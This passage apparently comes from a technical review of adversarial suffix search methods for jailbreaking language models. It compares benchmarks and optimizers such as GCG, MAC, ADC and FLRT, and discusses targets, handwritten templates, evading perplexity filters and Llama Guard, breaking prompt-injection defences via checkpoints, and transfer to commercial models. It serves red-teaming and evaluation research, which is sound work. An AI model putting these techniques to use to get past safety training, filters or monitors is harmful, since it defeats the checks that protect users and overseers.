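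GCQ, from Hayase and colleagues, makes random single-token swaps as RAL does, but it ranked lower. Ben-Tov and Sharif had it measure 1,024 candidates per step on the target model. The earlier figures of 8 billion parameters and 100 tokens of text give GCQ only about 180 steps, compared with nearly 6,000 for RAL. Measuring so many candidates per step may be why GCQ ranked lower, but GCQ also keeps a buffer of 128 suffixes, which RAL does not.

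MAC's lead over GCG has a similar problem, because MAC both averages gradients over steps and measures half as many candidates. The researchers later built a hybrid, McPAL, which adds MAC's averaging to PAL's 128 candidates. In a new ranking of 15 optimizers, McPAL had a mean rank of 3.26, PAL 3.49 and MAC 4.03. Adding the averaging to PAL improved the mean rank by 0.23, while replacing MAC's settings with PAL's improved it by 0.77. This suggests that the settings matter more than the averaging, but both differences are well below the new threshold of 1.60.

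### Smaller budgets and a different task

The ranking depends little on the budget unless the budget is very small. Ben-Tov and Sharif re-ranked the optimizers by the best loss each had reached at earlier points in the run. The rank correlation with the final order was 0.98 at a third of the full budget and 0.91 at a tenth, but it fell to 0.58 at a thirtieth (10¹⁶ FLOPs). At that budget, GCG would have taken only about 12 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model, too few to replace all 20 tokens in its suffix.

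The two beam searches, BEAST and AdvDecoding, ranked higher at small budgets than at large ones. They reached a low loss quickly and then stopped improving. Even early on, they were behind PAL, MAC and RAL. BEAST stops after measuring 225 candidates for each of its 20 tokens, a total of 4,500, while RAL can measure about 187,000 within the full budget. An evaluator with the full budget could run BEAST about 40 times and keep the best result.

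The researchers then repeated the comparison on embedding models, which search systems use to match documents to questions. Each optimizer added 30 tokens to a passage to make its embedding as similar as possible to those of a set of search queries. This task has no target reply and no refusal to overcome. The researchers ran each optimizer 96 times, once for each combination of four models, eight topics and three seeds. PAL had a mean rank of 2.31, MAC 2.48 and GCG 3.14, but these differences were not statistically significant. The correlation with the first ranking was 0.94, although the researchers had not adjusted any optimizer's settings for the new task. So the ranking is not specific to prompts that get past refusals.

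### Thirty-three methods on random targets

*Claudini* presented the second benchmark in March 2026, comparing 33 methods on making a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt contained only a 15-token suffix inside the chat template, and each run was limited to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Random targets test only the search, because methods can't exploit any tendency of the model to produce the target.

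The table gives the average loss over five models and the loss on Llama-2-7B alone. These figures are evidently averages per target token, since the sum over ten random tokens would be much larger.

| Method | Source of the changes | Five models | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with LSGM | Gradient, rescaled | 3.23 | 3.41 |
| TAO-Attack | Gradient | 3.26 | 3.84 |
| MAC | Gradient, averaged over steps | 3.85 | 3.42 |
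| GCG | Gradient | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| GCG++ | Gradient | 6.83 | 6.04 |
| Genetic search of Lapid and colleagues | Random | 10.51 | 8.66 |
| Random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues | Random | 12.33 | 9.82 |
| RAILS | Random | 13.01 | 11.11 |
| BEAST | Next-token probabilities | 13.58 | 11.34 |

A model that gave all of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. RAILS and BEAST had higher losses than this on Llama 2, so they left the target less likely than a uniform guess. GCG did far better, but its loss of 4.15 still means a typical probability of only 1.6% per token, so the chance of producing all ten target tokens in a row was close to zero. The benchmark measures partial progress toward a target that most methods come nowhere near producing.

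The losses in the table are high because good suffixes are hard to find, not because a suffix can't achieve a lower loss. A 15-token suffix has room for a copy of the whole target, which a model can repeat. When one of the AI agents in the study started its search from such a copy, the loss on Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.04, compared with 7.62 for GCG.

Gradient access did not guarantee a good result. Faster-GCG and MAGIC both beat GCG in their own papers, but here Faster-GCG averaged 10.83, slightly worse than the genetic search, and MAGIC reached only 5.18. LSGM's reported gain also appeared here, which is further evidence that correcting the gradient makes it more useful.

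### Why the two rankings differ

The two benchmarks broadly agree on the eight methods they share, so they conflict less than they first seem to. Both place MAC ahead of GCG and BEAST near the bottom. The strongest evidence for random swaps in Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking is RAL, but *Claudini* tested neither RAL nor GCQ. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test the genetic search, which was the best gradient-free method in *Claudini*.

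Nobody seems to have run RAL on random targets, so it's unknown whether it would match GCG there. GCG++ comes from the same paper as PAL and RAL and shares several of their improvements, but it did clearly worse than GCG on random targets. PAL ranked above GCG on harmful requests, so whatever makes these methods strong on that task may not help on random targets.

The choice of methods can't be the whole explanation, because some shared methods also changed order. On harmful requests, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues beat GBDA and PEZ, two methods that optimise soft mixtures of tokens. On random targets it did worse than both, with an average loss of 12.33, against 11.01 for GBDA and 11.21 for PEZ. But random search still beat both on the two Llama models, so the reversal depends on the model.

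#### Natural and random targets

The type of target is probably the most important difference. An agreeing reply to a request is ordinary text, and the request itself makes some of its words likely, so many small changes to the suffix can raise its probability. A target of ten unrelated tokens has neither advantage, so useful swaps are probably rarer and a good filter is more valuable. Next-token probabilities are an especially bad guide for these targets, because the suffixes that work may contain the target's own random tokens, which a language model would almost never propose.

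The results for RAILS fit this explanation. On harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, a stripped-down version of RAILS had nearly the same success rate as GCG. On the same model with random targets, the losses were 11.11 for RAILS and 4.15 for GCG. This is only indirect evidence, because the two experiments used different measures and different versions of RAILS. Neither benchmark ran the same code on both kinds of target, which would be a direct test.

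The two groups also allowed different tokens in the suffix. Ben-Tov and Sharif excluded special tokens and those with non-ASCII characters, while the search in *Claudini* was unrestricted. Excluding tokens shrinks the space a random search has to cover. If the excluded tokens are seldom useful, this filters out poor candidates without using any compute, which helps random search more than methods that already filter by gradient.

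The results for individual models suggest that vocabulary size could matter. The gap between random search and GCG was 4.4 to 6.1 on the Qwen and Llama models, but 12.4 on Gemma-7B and 11.0 on Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma models have the largest vocabularies of the five, about 256,000 tokens. They may differ in other relevant ways, and neither group tested restricting the vocabulary.

#### Stripped-down methods and smaller budgets

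*Claudini* removed most of the parts designed specifically to get past refusals, but kept a few that it considered part of a method's core algorithm. It tested the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues without the handwritten prompt, prepared starting suffixes, focus on the first target token, and grader. *Claudini* warns that a method that does poorly in this comparison may rely on such additions and still work well in practice.

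This helps to explain why methods with published success rates near 100% can do so badly. It explains little of the disagreement between the benchmarks, because Ben-Tov and Sharif also started every search from random tokens and used the same loss throughout. BEAST did badly in *Claudini* although it had the advantage of restarting until the budget ran out, so the extra compute was evidently not enough to make up for its proposals.

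The difference in budget is also an unlikely cause. *Claudini*'s budget was a third as large, but its texts were much shorter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a forward pass over 15 suffix tokens and 10 target tokens takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, so the budget covers about 286,000 measurements. If the chat template doubled the length of the text, the budget would still cover 143,000, not far below the roughly 187,000 in the other benchmark. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that cutting the budget to 10¹⁷ FLOPs hardly changed the ranking, though they tested this only on their own task.

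#### Untuned settings

Each benchmark mostly used the settings from the methods' original papers, which may suit some tasks and models better than others. Ben-Tov and Sharif left tuning for each model to later work. *Claudini* tuned 25 of the better methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, to try 100 configurations of each. It then tested the 12 most successful configurations on new targets and all five models.

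| Method | Original settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| TAO-Attack | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

Tuning lowered GCG's loss on every model and brought its average loss down to that of untuned TAO-Attack. An evaluator could therefore gain as much by tuning GCG as by switching to the newer method. A paper that compares its own tuned method with GCG at the 2023 settings could easily report an improvement of this size that is due entirely to tuning.

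Tuning can also make a method worse on other models. ADC, which optimises soft mixtures of tokens, improved from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen2.5-7B, the model used for tuning, but got worse on the other four. The program had found settings that suited one model and its training targets. In general, as tuning went on, loss on the training targets kept falling while loss on new targets stopped improving.

All 12 tuned configurations use gradients, so the test doesn't show how much tuning would help the gradient-free methods. The best of these would have to improve by 6.1 to match untuned GCG, about five times as much as GCG improved with tuning. Poor settings could well explain the ranking of gradient-based methods with similar losses, but they are less likely to explain the large gap between gradient-based and gradient-free methods.

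### Continuous relaxation

The lowest losses on random targets came from methods that AI agents wrote. Most of these methods use continuous relaxation instead of the usual token swaps. Continuous relaxation replaces the choice of one token at each position with a set of weights over the whole vocabulary. The weights at each position add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings. Weights can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them.

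The difficulty is converting a mixture back to real tokens. In the earlier toy example of gradient estimates, *river* had the embedding (1, 1) and a loss of 5, while *seven* had the embedding (4, 1) and a loss of 8. A mixture of two-thirds *river* and one-third *seven* has the embedding (2, 1) and a loss of 4. This is lower than the loss of either word, but a user can't type a mixture. Rounding it to the word with the larger weight gives *river*, which brings the loss back to 5.

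ADC (adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimization), a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues, handles this by reducing the number of tokens in each mixture during the search. One step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the current mixtures and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight.
2. Move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Count how many target tokens the model would still get wrong, and update a running average of this count, w.
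4. At each position, keep roughly the 2ʷ tokens with the largest weights and set the rest to zero.
5. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, and store the resulting suffix if it is the best so far.

With ten target tokens wrong, each position can mix about 1,024 tokens. With three wrong, it can mix eight, and with none wrong, it can use only one. The search therefore has the most freedom when it is far from the target and is increasingly restricted to real tokens as it gets close. PEZ and GBDA, the older relaxations that failed in the tests by Zou and colleagues, don't link the size of the mixture to progress on the target.

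ADC uses the gradient to adjust all 15 positions at once, rather than only to shortlist swaps. Each step of a version that optimises six suffixes in parallel needs about 18 forward passes' worth of compute for the gradients, plus six to evaluate the rounded suffixes. One GCG step with 512 candidates needs about 515, so ADC can take roughly 20 steps with the same compute. ADC has no gradient-free equivalent, because it consists almost entirely of following the gradient.

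ADC was unreliable with its original settings. It reached a loss of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, the lowest of any published method on any of the five models, but 8.62 on Qwen2.5-7B, where GCG reached 7.62. On average, ADC and GCG had almost equal losses.

### Methods written by AI agents

The agents in *Claudini* wrote search algorithms rather than suffixes. In the main experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of the existing methods. It then repeatedly proposed a variant, programmed it, tested it within the fixed budget and read the results. Over 100 experiments, the researchers moved the agent from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B, switching when progress stalled.

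The sixth variant combined ADC with LSGM, which rescales gradients inside the network. It already beat the best of the 2,500 configurations that Optuna had tried. Later variants mostly adjusted its settings. One useful change was to sum the losses of the parallel suffixes instead of averaging them, so that the number of suffixes no longer affected how fast each one moved. Many of the agent's other changes to ADC made it much worse.

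The two best variants had an average loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method and 3.26 for tuned GCG. Results varied widely between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two reached 0.27, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 76% per target token. On Llama-2-7B, the two scored 4.17 and 4.49, slightly worse than GCG with its original settings and much worse than tuned GCG, which reached 3.05. The agent had run 44 of its experiments on Llama 2, so lack of exposure to the model doesn't explain the poor results. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model would therefore have reason to run both kinds of search.

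An agent running on Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination of ADC and LSGM and reached 0.24 on Qwen2.5-7B. Both agents weakened LSGM's correction, which originally halves each module's part of the gradient. One agent reduced it by 15% and the other by 30%. This agreement makes it less likely that the first agent's result was a fluke, though both started from the same collection of methods.

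Claude did much worse without that collection. Its best training loss on Qwen2.5-7B was 2.12 with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 with the full collection. GPT-5.5 did worse than Claude in both conditions, with losses of 6.03 and 1.06. The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm among the results. Nearly all the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings, so the published methods still had a lot of room for improvement.

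These results favour gradients on random targets, but they don't measure how much a gradient shortlist helps. The agents started from a collection in which the best methods all used gradients, and the winning variants dropped the shortlist. The researchers did not ask an agent to build the best possible gradient-free search, which would have been a fairer test of how well random swaps can perform.

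### The missing test of logit-based swaps

Neither benchmark fully tests methods that propose tokens using a language model's probabilities. The ones they include, BEAST and AdvDecoding, only append tokens. FLRT, from Thompson and Sklar, also uses the probabilities to insert and replace tokens anywhere in the text, so it can revise early choices. Neither ranking includes its way of proposing swaps, although Ben-Tov and Sharif tested some of its losses separately.

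The experiments by Cardoso and colleagues come close to an equal-compute comparison, but their task was activating features inside a model. They ran a version of EPO in which half the edits were gradient swaps, a fifth were swaps drawn from the logits, and the rest were insertions and deletions. Each run took about 80 seconds on the same type of GPU. GCG found more strongly activating text for 63% of the 486 features, while EPO and BEAST were almost exactly even.

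This result is weak evidence about logit-based swaps. EPO optimised partly for fluent text, which the comparison did not score. GCG also optimised six prompts independently and kept the best, whereas EPO's population tended to fill up with minor variations of one prompt. Cardoso and colleagues attribute EPO's poor performance to these differences.

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) compares BEAST with a version of FLRT that doesn't use gradients, in automated auditing. In this setting, one language model holds conversations with another and then scores how strongly the second shows an unwanted behaviour. Each method added a suffix to the first model's messages and was tuned to take the same amount of time. In the main test, on Qwen3.5-4B, the average score was 33.5% for FLRT and 31.7% for BEAST, a difference well within the margins of error. Holding eight ordinary conversations for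 each scenario and keeping a high-scoring one gave 51.0%.

FLRT's ability to revise its text therefore brought no clear benefit over BEAST in this setting, but the searches were very short. FLRT ran for six steps of eight candidates with two restarts, so it tested fewer than a hundred candidates for each message. It had few chances to revise, especially since half its edits appended tokens. The two methods also used different losses, and FLRT's took more compute. The eight ordinary conversations also had eight chances to score well, while each search produced only one conversation.

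Skapars and Manino did not include GCG or any other gradient-based search, and they matched running time instead of FLOPs. No one seems to have compared FLRT's proposals with gradient and random swaps at equal compute, using the same loss and the same number of candidates per step.

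## From lower loss to unsafe output: success, readability and transfer

Both benchmarks ranked optimizers mainly by loss, but an evaluator wants to know whether a model will produce unsafe output. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested how well the two agree by giving the models the prompts found by their 14 optimizers and scoring the replies with StrongREJECT, a grader whose score reflects how fully a reply answers the harmful request. The rank correlation between loss and judged success was 0.90, so optimizers that reached a lower loss usually elicited more unsafe output.

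With 14 optimizers, a correlation of 0.90 means that a typical optimizer moves just under two places between the two rankings. That is small compared with the gap between HotFlip and PAL, but enough to swap optimizers that rank close together, such as PAL and GCG. The correlation also compares averages over 180 runs per optimizer, which remove most of the random variation between single runs, so it doesn't show that a suffix with slightly lower loss than another is more likely to work.

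The loss predicted the wording of the reply a little better than its harmfulness. Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured how closely each reply matched the target string, and this closeness had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss ranking. Some attacks fail even though the model produces the target.

### Agreeing first and refusing later

Thompson and Sklar found that strongly safety-trained models often begin to comply and then refuse. For example, a model might reply, "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes, but I can't share recipes." The token-forcing loss covers only the words up to *pancakes*, so it can be close to zero even when the attack fails.

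The tests of rescaled gradients by Qizhang Li, Yiwen Guo and colleagues indicate how often this happens. Plain GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B was 16 points below its exact-target rate. On Phi-3-Mini, rescaling the gradient raised the exact-target rate by 15 points but the success rate by only 5. Thompson and Sklar say Llama 2 and Phi-3 tend to reverse in this way, so a better optimizer may help less on them than its loss suggests.

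A search can also lower the loss without doing much to make the model comply. Thompson and Sklar's searches often wrote part of the target into the prompt, which encouraged the model to repeat it. Llama 2 was especially likely to go back to refusing after these prompts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem in *The Attacker Moves Second* with a language model they trained to write attacks. Its score depended on how likely the tested model was to output a certain phrase, and it learned to repeat the phrase many times. In *Claudini*, the search that started from a copy of the target also relied on copying. Copying is a fair solution when the task is to output random tokens, but it may do little to get past a refusal.

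Thompson and Sklar changed the loss in two ways to deal with this. Once a target token reaches a probability of 60%, raising it further no longer lowers the loss, so the search has to improve the remaining tokens. After the first few words, the loss measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those of a copy fine-tuned to comply. This favors prompts that keep the model complying, without requiring one exact wording.

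Turbal and colleagues keep the usual target but continue the search after the model produces it. Their program generates replies of up to 512 tokens and has a language model grade them. If replies keep becoming evasive after the target, the program penalises the tokens that begin the evasive part. Generating and grading whole replies checks the outcome more directly than the loss does, but takes extra compute.

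### Choosing a target the model might write

A target can also be poor because the model would almost never phrase a reply that way. For one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar found that Llama-3-8B gave the opening word "Here" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and "Sure" 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Both openings would signal compliance, but "Here" was 500 million times as likely. The loss on that first word would start at 12.4 for "Here" and 32.5 for "Sure", so a search that targets "Sure" has to reduce the loss much more for no obvious benefit.

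Ben-Tov and Sharif tested changes to the target and other parts of the attack in a controlled experiment on Gemma-3-12B. They used MAC as the optimizer throughout and ran it on 15 harmful requests with three random seeds each. They then added each suffix to 100 other requests and averaged the StrongREJECT scores. The table compares the median suffix for each change with the median for the basic attack.

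| Change | Median score across new requests |
|---|---|
| Loss that rewards beating the other tokens by a margin | Slightly lower |
| Extra loss term for attention to the suffix | Slightly lower |
| Extra loss term for moving away from refusal internally | Slightly higher |
| Target taken from a version of the model without refusals | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Handwritten text as the starting suffix | More than twice as high, but much more variable |
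| Handwritten template around the request | Highest, with every suffix above 60% |

The new target strings were the first 20 tokens of the modified model's reply to each request. Using that model's next-token probabilities, as Thompson and Sklar do, gave a similar improvement. In a second experiment, each search fitted one suffix to ten requests at once, and the better targets raised the median to about 2.9 times that of the basic attack. The experiments cover only one model, but they suggest that the standard target was limiting the search and that replacing it can help a lot without changing the optimizer.

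The best target may differ from the behaviour that the evaluator is testing for. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG against agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email. The attack hid instructions in text that the agent would read, and it succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular action. In a small test, GCG did better when the target was an ordinary sentence in which the agent said what it would do than when the target was the exact command for that action, written in a strict computer format. The sentence was probably easier to elicit.

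### When the template does most of the work

The template in Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiment comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used it with random search. To see how much it contributed by itself, Ben-Tov and Sharif combined it with a fixed filler suffix and ran no search. The average score was 72%, compared with 2% for the same suffix without the template. Searching for a better suffix inside the template added at most about six points. When the search fitted one suffix to ten requests, two of the attacks that used the template scored lower than the template alone.

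Success rates for random search are hard to interpret because the handwritten prompt template may account for much of the success. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3, the template never worked alone, so the search was essential. On Gemma-3-12B, the template could account for nearly all of a high success rate. The success rates might be similar in both cases, and only a run without the search would distinguish them.

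The same problem affects gradient-based searches, since MAC had little room to improve on the template in Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiment. When handwritten text accounts for most of an attack's success, comparing success rates shows little about whether to use gradients to choose token swaps.

### Low perplexity and high success on Llama 2

In 2024, Thompson and Sklar reported that FLRT could find prompts that were effective and fairly natural by a standard measure. They compared FLRT with published results for Llama-2-7B on harmful requests.

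| Method | Source of proposals | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient | 56% | Over 100,000 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | Gradient and next-token probabilities | 31% | 769 |
| AdvPrompter | Trained language model | 23% | 87 |
| BEAST | Next-token probabilities | 12% | Low |
| FLRT | Next-token probabilities | 96% | 33 |

FLRT showed that a prompt could have low perplexity and still work almost every time. It also reached a 93% success rate on Llama-3-8B with a perplexity of 33, and 95% on Phi-3-mini with a perplexity of 287. Before FLRT, these methods seemed to face a trade-off between success and low perplexity, since GCG had the highest success rate and by far the highest perplexity. COLD-Attack, which optimises continuous scores before converting them to text, was already an exception, with a 67% success rate and a perplexity of 27.

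The table is poor evidence that drawing proposals from a language model helps, however. BEAST and FLRT choose new tokens in nearly the same way, yet their success rates are 84 points apart. Most of that gap must come from FLRT's other changes, such as its objective, longer prompts and wider range of edits. These changes could also explain its lead over GCG. The papers also used different graders, and some of the earlier ones measured the perplexity of only the added text, while Thompson and Sklar measured the perplexity of the user's whole message.

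Prompts with a perplexity of 33 may still look odd to a person, because Thompson and Sklar left out their repetition penalty for these runs. When they used it and averaged perplexity over three models, they found a single prompt that worked on 88% to 90% of new requests for each model and had an average perplexity of 118.

### Attacks that have to pass a filter

A defender can measure the perplexity of each incoming message and reject any message above a threshold. This easily catches GCG's usual output. Turbal and colleagues tested a filter that rejected one in ten ordinary user prompts. With the filter, GCG's success rate fell from 69% to zero on Qwen2.5-7B and from 77% to zero on Mistral-7B. It also fell to zero on two Llama 3 models, where GCG had hardly worked without the filter. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion kept its success rates of 71% to 100%.

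This comparison favours the diffusion method for reasons besides its proposals. Its loss penalised high perplexity, while nothing in GCG discouraged gibberish. The program also collected at least eight promising prompts and used language models to choose among them. The filter was also very strict, and would reject about one in ten ordinary messages.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* describes a fairer test, in which the researchers adapted every attack to the same filter. Their filter needs no neural network. It uses counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of text, and estimates the probability that token b follows token a as

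P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a appears)

with a small correction so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. An eight-token stretch contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

where P₁ to P₇ are the probabilities of the pairs. The filter slides along the message eight tokens at a time and rejects it if this value goes above 38,276. Checking short stretches stops a long, ordinary message from hiding a few strange words in its average.

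Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in a thousand and a very strange one has a probability of one in a billion. A stretch with one strange pair has a perplexity of about 7,200 and passes the filter. With two strange pairs, the perplexity is about 52,000 and the filter rejects the message. The threshold is lenient because the researchers set it to accept 99.9% of ordinary text.

A given text always gets the same score, whichever model is under attack, and a search can look it up with almost no computation. The researchers changed each search to consider only text that would pass. The table gives average success rates over ten models, all with a safety-minded system prompt.

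| Attack | Uses handwritten text | Original, no filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues | Yes | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| BEAST | No | 10% | 10% |

GCG's success rate fell by only four percentage points when it could adapt, although Turbal and colleagues' stricter filter stopped it completely when it could not. Much of its gibberish therefore seems unnecessary. Random search also lost little on average, but its success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 82% to 63%. On that model, the original search had relied heavily on token pairs absent from the reference text.

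Random search ranks far above GCG, but only random search used a handwritten template, so the gap is little evidence of how well random swaps work. GCG and BEAST are easier to compare because neither used a template. With the filter in place, GCG did better than BEAST on nine of the ten models. BEAST's preference for likely tokens gave it no clear advantage, even in a test that required plausible text.

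Text can also look normal but have an obviously harmful purpose. Turbal and colleagues ran a second test with Llama Guard, a model that classifies whole messages as safe or unsafe. The genetic AutoDAN passed their perplexity filter and succeeded on 92% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, but on none with Llama Guard in place. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion still succeeded on 65% to 98% of requests across the four models, because the researchers had added Llama Guard's classification to its loss. The losses for AutoDAN and GCG did not include it, so the test mainly shows the value of including the defence in the objective.

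### Models and systems hardened against attack

Defences often look strong because researchers test them only with existing prompts or with searches that ignore the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, which included special instructions, additional training, filters and hidden checks. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

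The paper by Nasr and colleagues is weak evidence about token substitution because they ran a gradient attack based on GCG against only one of 12 defences, a protective prompt. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning reached 98% on the same defence. They chose the attack they expected to work best for each defence, and they consider gradient methods unreliable for language models. That opinion is informed, but they did not test it by running GCG on the other 11 defences.

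Their search-based attack kept a varied population of complete texts and used a language model to improve them based on feedback from earlier attempts, rather than swapping tokens at random. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against several defences, and 71% against one of the filters. On a selected set of scenarios, it succeeded in 69%, while human attackers succeeded in all of them. The human result came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and a scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded. The comparison shows that the search missed real weaknesses, but not that a typical person would do better.

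Token searches can also miss weaknesses, sometimes because they start from the wrong tokens. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, studied models with extra training to ignore instructions hidden in data. The attacks tried to make each model print a harmless word. Against a version of Llama-3-8B defended with SecAlign, GCG succeeded on 6% of prompts in its usual 500 steps and on only 12% with many more steps.

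The researchers then used checkpoints, copies of the model saved during the extra training. They searched for a suffix that worked on the undefended model, started the search on the next checkpoint from that suffix, and repeated this until they reached the finished model. Each checkpoint differed only slightly from the last, so the old suffix usually needed few changes. GCG's success rate on the finished model rose to 88%.

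The same approach raised BEAST's success rate from 0% to 80%. The test used only 20 prompts, so the margin of error runs from about 58% to 92%. BEAST normally only appends tokens, so Yang and colleagues had to change it to resample tokens at random positions, and some of the gain may come from this change. Even so, a gradient-based search and a gradient-free one both did badly from an ordinary start and well from a prepared one, so the starting point seems to have mattered much more than how the search proposed tokens.

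An outside attacker would not have the checkpoints, but when both the original and the defended weights are public, the attacker can blend them in different proportions to get a similar series of models. Yang and colleagues tried this with GCG and succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts. The low success rate of ordinary GCG had therefore made the defence look much stronger than it was.

### Transfer to other models

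The loss is an even less direct guide to success when an attacker searches on one model and uses the result on another. Yang and colleagues found that transfer depended heavily on how closely the models were related. A suffix found on their defended Llama-3-8B worked on 63.9% of new prompts when used against a defended Llama-3.1-8B. Suffixes found on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked against the same target, and neither did one that ordinary GCG had found on Llama-3-8B.

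A suffix also has to transfer to new requests, and more freedom in the search can make this harder. Yang and colleagues fitted suffixes of 20, 25 and 30 tokens to the same ten prompts, and each worked on all ten. On new prompts, their success rates were 75%, 64% and 46%. The longer suffixes seem to have fitted the original prompts too closely. Other researchers got better results from longer suffixes, but they tested them on the requests used in the search.

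Recent evidence suggests that text optimised with gradient-based proposals transfers poorly to commercial models. Hofer and colleagues optimised text with GCG on Qwen3-4B and tried it on other agents. It succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time within the same model family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These commercial models all date from 2025 and are no longer the strongest available.

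These low rates don't mean that the models were safe. Hofer and colleagues also tested TAP, in which a language model writes the hidden instructions and revises them after seeing how the agent responds. When run directly against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and at least one of four attempts succeeded in about 30% of cases. A failed transfer test shows that one suffix does not work, but it gives little evidence of what a direct search could find.

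*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes were more likely to work on other models if they shifted the original model's internal state further away from refusal. This pattern held for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but there was no significant effect in the other direction. GCG's ordinary loss doesn't measure this shift, so the suffix with the lowest loss may not transfer best. The paper proposes adding a term for the shift to the loss.

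The most recent result for random swaps is RAILS's high transfer rate to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It can't be compared with GCG's result on GPT-5, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old and relatively easy target and RAILS makes several attempts per request.

The evidence for language-model proposals is even older, and it shows that success depends heavily on the target model. Thompson and Sklar's prompt worked on about 90% of new requests for its three source models. On other models, it worked on 69% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12% to 15% for three versions of GPT-4, and only 3% for Llama-3-8B. Its fairly low perplexity did not make it transfer reliably. No one seems to have published a fair comparison of the three kinds of proposal, which would use the same source models, objective and number of attempts, and then test the results on the same recent models.
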